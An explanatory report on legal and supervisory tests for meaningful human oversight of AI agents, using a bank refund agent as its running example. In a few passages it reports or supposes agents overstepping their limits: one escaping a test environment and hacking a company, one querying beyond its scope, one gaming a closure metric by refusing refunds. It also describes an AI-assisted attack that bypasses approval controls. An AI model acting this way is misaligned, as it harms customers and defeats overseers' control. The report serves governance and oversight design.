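In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU laws. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI half of the package, which postponed Article 14, on 7 May 2026, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports. The half with the GDPR changes has moved more slowly. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise text for the member states, is dated 21 May, and the original Article 22 was still law in late August, when PPC Land described the new version as a proposal.

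The Commission's version would replace the right with a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. It would also make clear that a firm may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would matter most for the contract exception. At present, a bank that calls automation "necessary" for its contracts has to explain why the staff who used to handle refunds couldn't continue. The proposed wording would greatly weaken the objection that staff could do the work, so the bank would have less reason to pretend that a person had decided.

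### The British test

The UK has already made a change of this kind. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can specify by regulation which cases do or don't qualify.

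Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. Firms may automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

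The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published its interpretation for consultation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), updated on 31 March. Reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. People who design or build the system don't count as involved just for doing so, because their work ends before there is a real decision to influence, so the refund bank couldn't rely on the engineers who wrote the agent's rules. A person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The guidance is still a draft, and the final version was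 expected later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A reject button might provide that opportunity even if nobody ever pressed it. Because Parliament worded this test differently, it is harder for a bank to argue that "meaningful involvement" requires only that a person has such a button.

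### California and Colorado

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, California's rules cover automated decision-making technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The duties apply when a business uses it for a significant decision about a consumer. A person counts as involved only on three conditions. They must understand what the output means and how to use it, they must analyse it together with whatever other information is relevant, and they must have the power to decide differently if their analysis points that way. If any of these is missing, the decision legally counts as made without human involvement, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. Littler's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations* adds that adequate involvement takes a tool out of these rules entirely, and that even simple rule-based tools can fall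 under them.

An engineer could start work from the Californian test but not from the word "meaningful". However, the test doesn't specify who decides what other information is relevant. If the bank gives its employee only the agent's summary and calls that the relevant information, the employee might formally pass the test while having no way to notice a mistake in the summary.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before the act had taken effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers technology used to "materially influence" consequential decisions in areas including financial and lending services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). A recommendation can materially influence even a person who considers it carefully, so careful human review doesn't reliably take a decision outside the law. The law's aims include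 securing human review, notice and recordkeeping, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the legislature dropped the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosure requirements by the same date.

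### What a system would have to record

None of these laws prescribes a list of log entries. The Dutch authority's consultation document comes closest, with questions about what assessors see, how many cases they handle and whether they feel free to disagree. The authority warns that the document is not a checklist. The table lists facts that a bank could record for each refusal, based on the various tests.

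| What the test asks | What to record | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer consider the relevant information? (Dutch authority, California) | Documents opened, and whether before or after the agent's proposal appeared; any contact with the customer | Whether the reviewer read what was open |
| Was there enough time? (Dutch authority) | Active time on the case; cases assigned that day | How much time is enough |
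| Could the reviewer interpret the output? (ICO draft, California) | Training completed, and the version of the agent it covered | Whether the reviewer understood this case |
| Could the reviewer change the result? (all of the above) | Permissions held at that moment; any second approval needed for a change | Whether a manager discouraged changes |
| Did the review come before the effect? (ICO draft) | Time of the decision and time the letter left | Whether the reviewer had already settled on the answer |
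| Did the review affect outcomes? (Uber, SCHUFA) | The proposal, the final decision and the reason; the share of proposals changed | Whether the unchanged proposals were right |

In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager gets an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never learned how to make changes in the system. A log of permissions would not show this problem. In another example, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its designers and assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A bank that measured its complaints staff on money paid out would create much the same pressure. The approval log would not show that pressure, so the bank would have to keep the staff targets with the log.

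It is also hard to judge whether a reviewer spent enough time on a case. The Dutch authority says that less time makes intervention less meaningful, but that no amount is ideal in every context. The recorded time can also overstate how carefully a case was reviewed, because the case may stay open while the reviewer is away.

The override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change, is probably the figure a court or regulator will ask for first. The Dutch authority's final guidance of July 2025 includes it among the things to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. But a low rate can result from an accurate agent or a careless reviewer. Suppose the agent's refusals are right 98 times in 100. A perfect reviewer would change two of every hundred and a careless one would change none, a difference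 that could be hard to detect over a single day. If the agent were wrong in 15 cases out of 100, a reviewer who changed two would be missing at least 13. The bank therefore needs an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong before it can use the override rate as evidence.

The consultation document suggests that organisations get evidence of independent judgement by having assessors decide some cases before the algorithm gives any input, then comparing their answers with the algorithm's. This would also give the bank the kind of examples Uber couldn't offer, with dates, documents and reasons.

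### The employee who confirms a refusal

Suppose a customer complains that the bank charged a 340-euro fee twice. The refund agent concludes that the charges were for two different services and proposes a refusal. An employee sees a short summary with two buttons, "confirm" and "change". She has six hours to review 300 such proposals, or 72 seconds each. She confirms this one after 20 seconds without opening the list of transactions, and the bank sends the letter.

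It is uncertain whether the refusal is serious enough for Article 22. The customer could argue that it has a legal effect because the bank is denying a debt under their contract. The bank could answer that the refusal leaves the customer's legal claim unchanged, and that losing 340 euros is not comparable to losing a loan or a livelihood. The customer's circumstances and the agent's method might also matter. An agent that only compares two charges does little profiling, but if it also scored how trustworthy the customer's earlier complaints had been, the case would look much more like SCHUFA.

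If the effect is significant, the bank has a weak case that the employee's involvement counts. The log shows one click, no documents and no contact with the customer, which is close to what the Amsterdam court called symbolic. The bank would have a stronger case if the employee had opened both charges, checked them against the fee schedule and written down why they were separate, and if it could produce other cases in which she had reversed the agent.

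Even that might not be enough under SCHUFA. If employees confirm almost every refusal, a customer can argue that the agent's proposal is the real decision. The bank's best reply is that SCHUFA involved two companies and the Court wanted to prevent a situation in which neither could explain the score. A bank that runs its own agent has both the proposal and the final decision, so it can't send the customer back and forth between two companies. But the Court's reasoning about the score's determining role doesn't obviously depend on the number of companies, so a national court could accept or reject the bank's argument.

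In the UK the bank could instead accept that the refusal is automated, tell customers so, and move the employee to the appeals, where she would have far more than 72 seconds per case. This might well be better for customers who complain again but worse for those who give up after the first letter. The bank would also have to check that the agent's decision didn't rely on sensitive data, which isn't simple because a list of transactions can include payments to a clinic or a church.

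The 20-second confirmation would fail the Californian test because the employee didn't analyse the output together with other relevant information. It is less clear whether the rules apply to this refusal, since they cover only significant decisions. California's privacy act also exempts much of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law. In Colorado, the bank would have to ask whether refusing to return a fee is a consequential decision about a financial service. If it is, more careful review by the employee would not on its own exempt the agent from the law.

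The risk committee's instruction about "material customer payments" wouldn't cover this case. A refusal moves no money, so a rule that holds payments above a certain amount would let every refusal through, however much the customer had asked for.

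## What supervisors' guidance asks of firms that deploy AI agents

Financial supervisors write mostly for firms that have not yet released their system, whereas courts and data protection authorities usually judge a reviewer's part in a decision after someone has complained about it. During 2026, supervisors became more specific about what an AI agent may do before a person has to step in. The Financial Stability Board's June draft is the most detailed. It contains twelve "sound practices", four on governing AI across the firm and eight on managing a particular use. Sound Practice 10 covers human oversight.

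The draft calls the practices a menu. Large, highly connected firms may need more of them, while small firms and low-risk uses may need fewer. The practices are not binding, but the FSB "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to consult them.

### Sound Practice 10 in the June draft

Under Practice 10, firms should match their oversight of each use to its materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft treats oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, which excludes much oversight that is only nominal. For example, a complaints handler who is allowed to reject refunds but loses her bonus when the queue slows down lacks the incentive to intervene, even though she has the ability and authority.

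Some of the suggestions are administrative. Firms can list who is responsible for each stage of a system's life in a responsibility matrix, train those people for that stage, and assign monitoring after release to staff who didn't design or develop the system. The drawback of separate monitoring is that the engineer who built the refund agent probably knows how it behaves better than anyone in the complaints department. The FSB accepts this drawback for the sake of objectivity. A bank could reduce it by having the engineer write down the agent's known weaknesses before handing it over.

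For agents in particular, the draft lists steps that financial institutions take. One is to set boundaries by defining which actions the agent may never perform and which need human approval at a checkpoint. The two kinds of action require different software. If the refund agent may never change a customer's address, the engineer doesn't give it a tool for doing so. For an action that needs approval, the engineer provides the tool, and the software holds each call until a person responds.

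The draft gives high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people first defined for the agent as two examples of what should wait at a checkpoint. The second is fairly easy to program if someone has written down the scope as a list of tools and accounts, because any call to something not on the list can be held. If the scope is a sentence such as "resolve customer complaints about fees", a program can't determine whether looking up the customer's mortgage is outside it.

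The FSB also suggests monitoring which tools and data an agent uses, since an agent that queries more databases or customer records than its task requires may be exceeding its scope. Firms can log the agent's reasoning at each point where it makes a decision on its own, the tools it used, and the final outcome, including the measure of success it used. Recording that measure could be useful for refunds, because an agent that records "customer satisfied" will probably pay too much, and one that records "case closed" may learn to refuse refunds. The log of tool calls is still better evidence than the agent's own explanations.

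A firm can also give each agent its own documented identifier. Without one, the payment log might show only that "the complaints system" paid a refund, and the bank couldn't tell which of several agents had started to misbehave. The draft's chapter on cyber security adds the principle of least privilege, under which an agent and any sub-agents get only the permissions they need. The identifier helps here too, because permissions have to be assigned to a particular person or system.

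### Approval above "a certain value"

The FSB comes closest to the bank's problem when it discusses agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' funds. It mentions human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, restrictions on direct access to payment systems so that a person has to make the payment, and an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

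An engineer could build any of these, but the first two are hard to combine. If the refund agent has no direct access to payments and an employee must carry out every one, the value threshold has no effect, because even a 12-euro refund waits for a person. A threshold is useful only if the agent can get small refunds paid without one. The bank might put a separate program between the agent and the payment system, which would pay the agent's requests below the limit and hold the rest. The agent would never have the payment system's credentials. It is debatable whether this satisfies the suggestion about direct access, since no person carries out the small payments. The bank's risk function should decide that before anyone writes the program.

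"Dual authorisation" also needs a definition. In a payments department, it normally means that one employee enters a payment and another releases it. If the agent enters a refund and one employee releases it, the software will show two parties, and an engineer might reasonably think the requirement is met, even though only one person has looked at the refund. A committee that wants two people to look at each refund has to specify that in the requirement.

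The draft gives no amount, and it doesn't specify whether the value covers a single transaction or everything the agent pays a customer in a week. It also doesn't specify who may change the amount later. A bank can therefore copy the sentence into its policy without deciding any of these points.

### Looking for rubber-stamping

According to the draft, firms can analyse the reviewers as well as the agent. It suggests investigating cases where reviewers consistently approve the agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping, and cases where they override the agent so often or in such a way that it seems badly misaligned with the task.

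"Consistently" has to be defined as a number of approvals in a row, and like the override rate, that number means little without an estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the refund agent is wrong in one case out of 200 and its errors occur independently. A perfect reviewer who handles 300 cases would approve all of them unchanged about 22% of the time (0.995 to the power of 300). The probability of a perfect reviewer approving 1,000 in a row is below 1%, so a run that long warrants questions. If the agent were wrong only once in 2,000 cases, a run of 1,000 approvals would be ordinary. The bank can set an alert for long runs of approvals, but it has to revise the alert whenever the agent's error rate changes, and it can't treat a short run as evidence of anything.

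Reviewers who learn that the bank investigates unbroken runs of approvals may start to reject a harmless refund now and then to avoid the alert. Having a colleague check a sample of the approved cases would be safer, but it takes more time.

The draft also suggests that firms set triggers for changing the form of oversight, based on performance figures or requests from users. The refund bank might let the agent pay small refunds without approval, then return to approving each one if customers reopen more than a set share of cases. The bank would need a second number to determine when the agent could pay without approval again, or it would switch back and forth every few days.

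The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that the draft prefers human in command for agents. This is compatible with the approval checkpoints as long as few actions reach them. If the bank sets the threshold so low that 1,500 of the agent's 2,000 daily refunds wait for approval, it has gone back to the kind of review the FSB thinks impractical. The draft leaves ultimate accountability with the financial institution and individuals, whoever or whatever does the monitoring.

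### What the draft asks of boards

Practices 1 to 4 are about the people above the product owner. Under the first, the board and senior management should consider AI when they set the firm's risk appetite and its tolerance, the boundary for a specific risk. They should take into account how autonomous a system is, how it might affect customers, and what data and outside suppliers it depends on. The risk appetite, which the draft calls a "coherent bridge" between the board and management, then guides decisions lower in the firm, including those on human oversight and escalation.

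The board needs information to check that human oversight works in practice. The FSB lists business plans, audit reports, and reports on risk, performance and failures. It adds that firms may include measures such as time saved, use by staff and customer satisfaction. These examples don't include figures on oversight itself, although a board can ask for them. A board that followed the list could know how many hours the refund agent had saved without learning how many refunds a person had checked, or how many of those the person had changed.

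Practice 2 calls for clear roles, which can build on the three lines of defence. Audit, evaluation, risk management and testing should stay separate from the development team, and the people who do this work should have the skills and standing to challenge that team. Under Practice 3, the firm adds AI to its existing risk framework and keeps an accurate record of each use, covering the approved and prohibited applications, the known limitations, and who is accountable.

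In a case study in the draft, some banks record each agent's identifier, the tools it can access, its components and its guardrails. Some banks reuse one agent for several purposes, so they track risks for each agent as well as for each use. The more mature ones "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and enter the permitted scope in the inventory. Other banks, which have less AI so far, keep the inventory in a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet can hold the same facts, but a program can't easily consult it before a tool call, so the scope that the software enforces may come to differ from the scope that the risk function approved.

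Under Practice 4, firms should keep learning by treating near misses and unusual behaviour as reasons to review their controls, and by training all staff to recognise over-reliance on a machine's output. At the refund bank, an overpayment that a reviewer caught by luck would be a near miss. Because the bank lost no money, it would normally go unrecorded unless the approval screen lets the reviewer report it.

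The draft's last practice, on suppliers, matters to the refund bank if it buys its agent. When a supplier won't provide enough information, the firm can compensate with extra testing, a limited first use, closer monitoring or stricter approval for certain actions. The draft calls such controls "sub-optimal". Human approval is a reasonable precaution here, but it partly substitutes for knowledge about the model that the reviewer also lacks.

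### The final version of 15 October

The wording described so far comes from the June draft. The final report kept the twelve practices, which remain voluntary. Its revisions cover agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, as DIGIT reported on the day of publication.

The most important change for engineers is that the final version says firms should set "clear, risk-based" triggers for human approval. The June draft listed human approval at checkpoints among the steps that firms take, and used the word "triggers" for the move between forms of oversight. The final version also calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, the FSB's reasons were feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Reuters also mentions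 a series of incidents as background, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The requirements to be "clear" and "risk-based" conflict slightly. A limit of 200 euros is clear but only loosely reflects risk, since a refund of 150 euros to an account opened yesterday may be more suspicious than one of 400 euros to a customer of twenty years. A risk score that combines account age, amount and complaint history would reflect risk better, but it would be harder for the committee to understand and for the reviewer to explain. A bank could use both, with the fixed limit applying regardless of the score.

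The FSB also removed the June draft's suggestion of adapting human resources controls to agents in a way that treats them as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead asks firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret the goals they receive in unexpected ways.

Like an employee, an agent should have something like an identity card, a job description, a manager and limited access to systems. But an agent's past performance is a less reliable reason to (say) loosen its limits. If a new complaints handler makes no serious mistakes for a year, the bank might raise the amount she may pay without approval. Her record is decent evidence about next year because she'll be much the same person. A refund agent's record may be poor evidence if the supplier replaces the underlying model. An agent's errors can also affect more customers, since a handler's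 misunderstanding affects only her own cases, while an agent that misreads a new fee schedule may do so in every case on the same morning. The bank therefore needs to review an agent's limits after each change of model, whatever the agent's record.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. Four British regulators issued a joint statement on 30 October, and the Authority added a page on agents in November. The Authority had said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Those rules already require firms such as banks to name senior managers who answer for particular parts of the business, though the responsible manager may be several levels above the person who set an agent's refund limit.

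Examples of good and poor practice give a firm something to compare itself with, which a principle alone doesn't. They are less useful for cases that fall between the two, and an engineer needs help to turn them into a test.

British regulators and firms also work on these questions together. The Bank of England and the Authority set up an AI Consortium in May 2025 to gather information on how financial firms develop and use AI. A separate group of public bodies and firms maintains a library of crisis scenarios for testing. The FSB describes one, added in 2026, in which an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get around a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts, and use them for theft and unauthorised transactions. Such an attacker could get past the approval step, because the software checks whether an authorised account has approved the refund and the attacker has one. Requiring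 a second approver doesn't help if the attacker can create two accounts, so the bank would have to protect the creation of approver accounts at least as well as the payments.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agents in any sector in January 2026. It recommends defining when an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include payments. If the refund bank held every irreversible action for approval, it would hold nearly all refunds, because customers can spend the money within minutes, and probably the letters as well. If it used a value threshold instead, it would hold neither the small refunds nor the letters. A bank might combine irreversibility and value by asking how much irreversible harm the agent could do before someone noticed.

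In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in financial firms. It proposed that firms judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. In 2023, the Authority had brought banks, industry associations and technology companies together in Project MindForge, which produced a white paper on generative AI in banking that year and a toolkit for managing AI risks in March 2026. The toolkit makes Singapore's approach more practical than principles alone would. The companies that have to apply it helped to write it, which probably makes it easier to implement but may also make it less demanding.

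### Guidance for American examiners

US supervisors have long had guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused, but the current principles don't cover agents. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a separate framework for its examiners, along with a short bulletin introducing it, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). In a footnote to the framework, OCC (2026) explains that the model-risk principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic models. The US government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI that autumn, so the term includes the refund agent.

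The OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks. Nor does the OCC expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Oddly, this means that a bank's conventional credit model falls under principles on how to manage models, while its refund agent, which can move money, falls mainly under a document addressed to examiners. The bank must still control the agent's risks through its ordinary risk management, and it has good reason to read the framework because its examiners will use it.

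The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six headings. The component on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls appears under both "control", which includes measures that can prevent an unsafe or unauthorised action, and "oversight", which covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it. The refund bank might expect one complaints handler to do both. She can stop a bad refund that appears on her screen, but she cannot monitor the 1,700 refunds that never reach her.

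The OCC says controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Focusing on consequences helps risk committees, whose members often can't judge a neural network but can usually judge what a wrong payment would cost. The Singaporean proposal differs in emphasis, counting complexity as one of its three factors.

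A bank may base its risk classification on the potential consequences, how much agency it has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. The third factor can become circular. Suppose the bank rates the refund agent as low-risk because an employee approves every refund. A year later, the product owner removes the employee on the grounds that low-risk systems don't need approval of every action, even though the low rating depended on her approvals. To avoid this, the bank can rate the agent twice, once without the reviewer and once with her, and use the first rating to decide how much oversight the agent needs.

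The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI. It says examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational and credit risk. The FSB's draft similarly asks boards to consider AI within the risk appetite they already set. Under either approach, the limit on what an agent may pay without human involvement will probably be in a document about payments or operational risk, so engineers need to know to look there.

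NIST, the US standards institute, is doing more detailed technical work on agents. The FSB's draft cites it among the organisations developing best practices. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what those agents are authorised to do. Banks could eventually use such work to decide how to issue the identifiers that the FSB recommends.

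### How specific supervisors should be

The FSB invited comments on its draft until 22 July, and the listed respondents range from the American Bankers Association to the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026). In its letter of 21 July, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, asked for the guidance to stay principles-based and objected to turning the practices into prescriptive expectations (GFMA, 2026). JPMorgan Chase likewise supported practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to how a firm uses AI and to the AI's effects.

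Their worry is realistic. In August, Skadden was already advising financial institutions to consider comparing their governance with the FSB's framework. If enough banks do so, examiners may start to ask why a particular bank hasn't adopted a given practice, and optional practices may gradually be treated as requirements. A bank could then spend its effort documenting controls that make little difference to its own agents.

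Supervisors also have good reasons not to set amounts. A limit of 500 euros might cover almost every refund at a retail bank and none at a bank for shipping companies. If the limit were published, fraudsters would know to ask for 499 euros. An agent's abilities can also change several times while a supervisor is consulting on one rule.

Some supervisors agree with the industry, at least on low-risk uses. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of these uses, according to coverage of her July speech (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She also chairs the FSB committee to which the association addressed its letter. The final report still became firmer on agents, so her preference was evidently compatible with tougher wording on high-risk uses.

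Firmer rules could cover risks that general principles tend to miss. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB as an individual, argues that the unit of risk in agentic systems is the hand-off between agents, where information and accountability can get lost. US model-risk guidance was broad enough to cover hand-offs in principle, but banks applied it by listing, validating and assigning an owner to each model separately. Suppose one agent at the refund bank summarises complaints and another decides on payment. The summary leaves out that the customer has already received half the money. Both agents might pass their own tests, and neither owner would feel responsible for the omission. A supervisor who specifically asked for tests of hand-offs would close this gap sooner than one who asked for sound risk management.

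Competition is another reason to set a common minimum. A bank that holds more refunds for approval will be slower than its rivals, and its product owner will get regular complaints about the delay. A common minimum would put all banks under the same constraint. It would also help a small bank that buys its agent, because a supplier can ignore one customer's request for a better approval screen more easily than a requirement that applies to all its customers.

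Supporters of principles and supporters of prescription disagree less than those labels suggest. JPMorgan Chase, which favours a focus on outcomes, still proposed fairly exact records of who had started, approved, configured or supervised an agent. The strongest objections are to supervisors choosing the values. They apply much less to a requirement that each firm choose a value, record it with the name of the person who approved it, and be able to show that the software enforces it. The FSB's final wording on triggers partly meets this requirement, but it is voluntary and lets each firm decide what is clear enough. A supervisor could make it binding without setting an amount in euros.

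The guidance supplies some parts of a specification and leaves others to the firm, as the table shows for the refund bank.

| Item | What the guidance supplies | What the bank must still specify |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Clear and risk-based (FSB final report); high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's scope (FSB draft); high-stakes or irreversible actions (Singapore's agent framework) | Conditions that a program can check before each tool call |
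| Values | Human approval or dual authorisation above "a certain value" (FSB draft) | The amount, the period over which refunds add up, and who may change it |
| Named people | A responsibility matrix, and monitors who did not develop the system (FSB draft); accountable senior managers (UK) | Who approves refunds on each shift, who replaces them, and who set the limit |
| Records | Agent identifiers, transactions, tools used, reasoning and outcome (FSB draft) | The exact log entries, how long to keep them, and who reads them |

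## How a risk committee turns a principle into an instruction

Supervisors let each bank decide the amounts, the names and the log entries. So far, the refund bank has only one sentence from its risk committee: "a human must be in the loop for material customer payments". The committee members weren't necessarily careless. The sentence sounded strict, and they could all agree to it because each could interpret it differently.

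### What reaches the committee

At large banks, a board committee often sets the risk appetite for the whole bank, and an executive committee of senior managers applies it to particular products. GFMA wants boards to concentrate on strategy, risk appetite, accountability and challenge, and to leave the technical approval of models to others. IBM, which advises banks on AI governance, recommends clear delegations of authority (limits on what each body or manager may approve) and routes for escalating decisions to the board. The refund agent would therefore probably go to the executive committee, unless the possible losses exceeded what that committee may accept.

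The members receive legal advice, a risk assessment and a business case. The lawyers might write that Article 14 probably doesn't apply to the agent, but that some refusals could count as automated decisions under the GDPR, so people should review decisions that seriously affect customers. The independent risk function rates the agent's risk without controls (the inherent risk) and with them (the residual risk). It might recommend requiring staff approval for large refunds, because the bank can rarely recover an overpayment. The product owner's business case sets out what the agent costs and how many working hours it saves.

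These papers can contradict each other without anyone noticing. Suppose the risk function assumes that staff will review 300 of the 2,000 daily refunds, while the business case is based on 50. At four minutes each, 300 reviews take 20 hours a day, or about three full-time employees, while 50 take a little over three hours. The committee's sentence allows either figure. The product owner will discover the difference when the queue fills up, and by then the easiest solution is to classify fewer payments as material.

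### What the committee decides and sends out

The committee has to check whether the agent fits within the risk appetite. If the board accepts 200,000 euros a year in losses from payment errors and other systems already cause most of that, the agent can add only a little more. The committee also assigns the agent a risk tier, which determines how much testing and oversight the bank's policies require, and attaches conditions to its approval. It can also approve the agent in stages. The FSB draft mentions supervised experiments in a controlled environment and pilot phases before deployment. In a pilot, staff might approve every refund for three months, which would give the committee figures on how often the agent is wrong.

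The committee should name the person who may accept the risk that remains. If the head of complaints may accept expected losses of up to 50,000 euros a year, she can adjust the limit for small refunds without waiting for the next meeting. If the committee names nobody, whoever enters the limit into the system decides how much risk to accept.

The committee's decisions are recorded in several documents. A policy applies to many systems and changes rarely. A control statement covers one agent and sets out who does what, when, and with what evidence, so that an auditor can test it. The minutes record what the committee approved and on what conditions. The sentence about the refund agent comes from the minutes, where a secretary wrote it to record a decision. The trouble began when somebody copied it into the engineers' task list as if it were a control statement.

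### The business, the risk function and the auditors

Each of the three lines of defence has a different role in the control statement. The product owner should draft it, because the department that benefits from the agent is also accountable for its losses. The independent risk function can ask why the limit is 500 euros and not 200, and advise against release if the answer is poor. It shouldn't write the statement, because it would later have to assess its own work. Internal audit then tests whether the control exists and works.

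Because the committee left its condition undefined, the product owner can't plan staffing and the risk function can't estimate the residual risk. Both depend on how many payments a person will see. If the auditor asks for proof that a human was in the loop and gets a log full of approvals, she has no standard by which to call the control a failure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article on AI safety, uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening it. It recommends replacing nominal claims about a human in the loop with explicit tests of what reviewers can do. The auditor could run such a test only if the control statement specified what the reviewer should be able to do.

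The risk function also needs people who understand agents well enough to challenge the business. In a survey of bank chief risk officers by EY (2026) and the Institute of International Finance, 54% named a skills gap in AI and data analytics as a challenge in adopting AI within risk management. One response is to reserve those people for the systems that need them most. GFMA suggests that the business could test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line. That seems reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it gives the business a financial interest in calling its systems low-risk. The risk function could leave the testing to the business and still check the risk classification.

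Risk and AI managers at a New York roundtable in June 2026 objected that making a single owner accountable often burdens the people least able to control the outcome, according to *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored account of the event. The head of complaints, for example, may answer for refund losses while the payments department controls the transfers and a supplier controls the model. She still needs to be accountable for the whole, but others have to answer for the parts she can't control.

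### How the sentence loses its meaning

Suppose the legal advice refers to "decisions that significantly affect customers", and the risk assessment, which is mostly about losses, refers to "high-value payments made in error". The committee merges the two into "material customer payments", which excludes refusals because a refusal isn't a payment. The product owner wants something the engineers can start on, so she writes "add manual approval for large refunds" in the task list. This also excludes goodwill payments, although the committee would probably have counted them. The engineer needs a number, finds that an older system requires a supervisor's approval above 500 euros, and uses the same threshold.

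Everyone has followed their instructions, but the refusals that worried the lawyers get no review, and someone chose the 500-euro threshold years ago for staff who each handled perhaps 40 refunds a day.

"Material" is a particularly confusing word because banks already use it in other ways. In financial reporting, an error is material if it could influence people who rely on the accounts, which at a large bank may mean many millions of euros. IBM advises banks to align their definitions of materiality for AI with their existing frameworks. This is sensible for rating whole systems, but if the bank in the refund example used the accounting definition, no refund would ever be material. Skadden, summarising the FSB's draft for clients, advises them to define mandatory review points "for material decisions", but a bank could follow this advice and still leave "material" undefined.

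The sentence also leaves open who reviews and when. It would allow approval by a temporary employee in her first week, or a review after the payment, while the bank can still recall the transfer.

A case study in the FSB's draft shows that a short condition can be much clearer. A large bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The fraud analytics team must approve every new rule before the bank uses it, so the condition states who reviews what, and when. The review is manageable because the team checks rules rather than the millions of payments the bank processes daily. An engineer could start work from this condition, but would still have to ask what the team sees and what happens to a proposal that nobody answers.

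### The questions an instruction must answer

Engineers need answers to seven questions before they can build the refund agent's approval step. The table suggests who should decide each one and whose knowledge they need.

| Question | Who decides | Whose knowledge they need |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need a person? | Risk committee | Engineers, for a list of everything the agent can do; lawyers, for decisions that affect customers' rights |
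| Above what limits? | Product owner, within the losses the committee accepts | Risk function, for expected losses; engineers, for what the software can add up |
| Which people, with what authority? | Head of complaints | Payments department, for who may release money; risk function, for the training required |
| What do they see? | Product owner | Experienced complaints handlers, for what reveals an error; engineers, for what the system can retrieve |
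| How long does the system wait? | Product owner | Shift managers, for staffing; lawyers, for deadlines on complaints |
| What happens if nobody answers? | Risk committee | Engineers, for which outcomes they can reverse |
| What record proves the review? | Risk function | Auditors, for acceptable evidence; engineers, for what the system can log |

The committee can't answer all of these because it doesn't know what the payment system can retrieve or how many people work on Sundays. It may also meet only once a month, which is too seldom if a waiting time needs changing after two days. The engineers know what the software can do but have no authority to accept losses for the bank or to tell the complaints department whom to train.

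The committee should decide the sixth question, what the software does when nobody answers, because the choice can affect the bank's losses as much as the limit does. Engineers call this a default setting and might choose it quickly as a technical detail. If the software pays a refund whenever nobody answers within four hours, the approval step only delays payment, and on a busy day most of the held refunds might go out unread. If the software never pays without an answer, customers wait for money the bank owes them.

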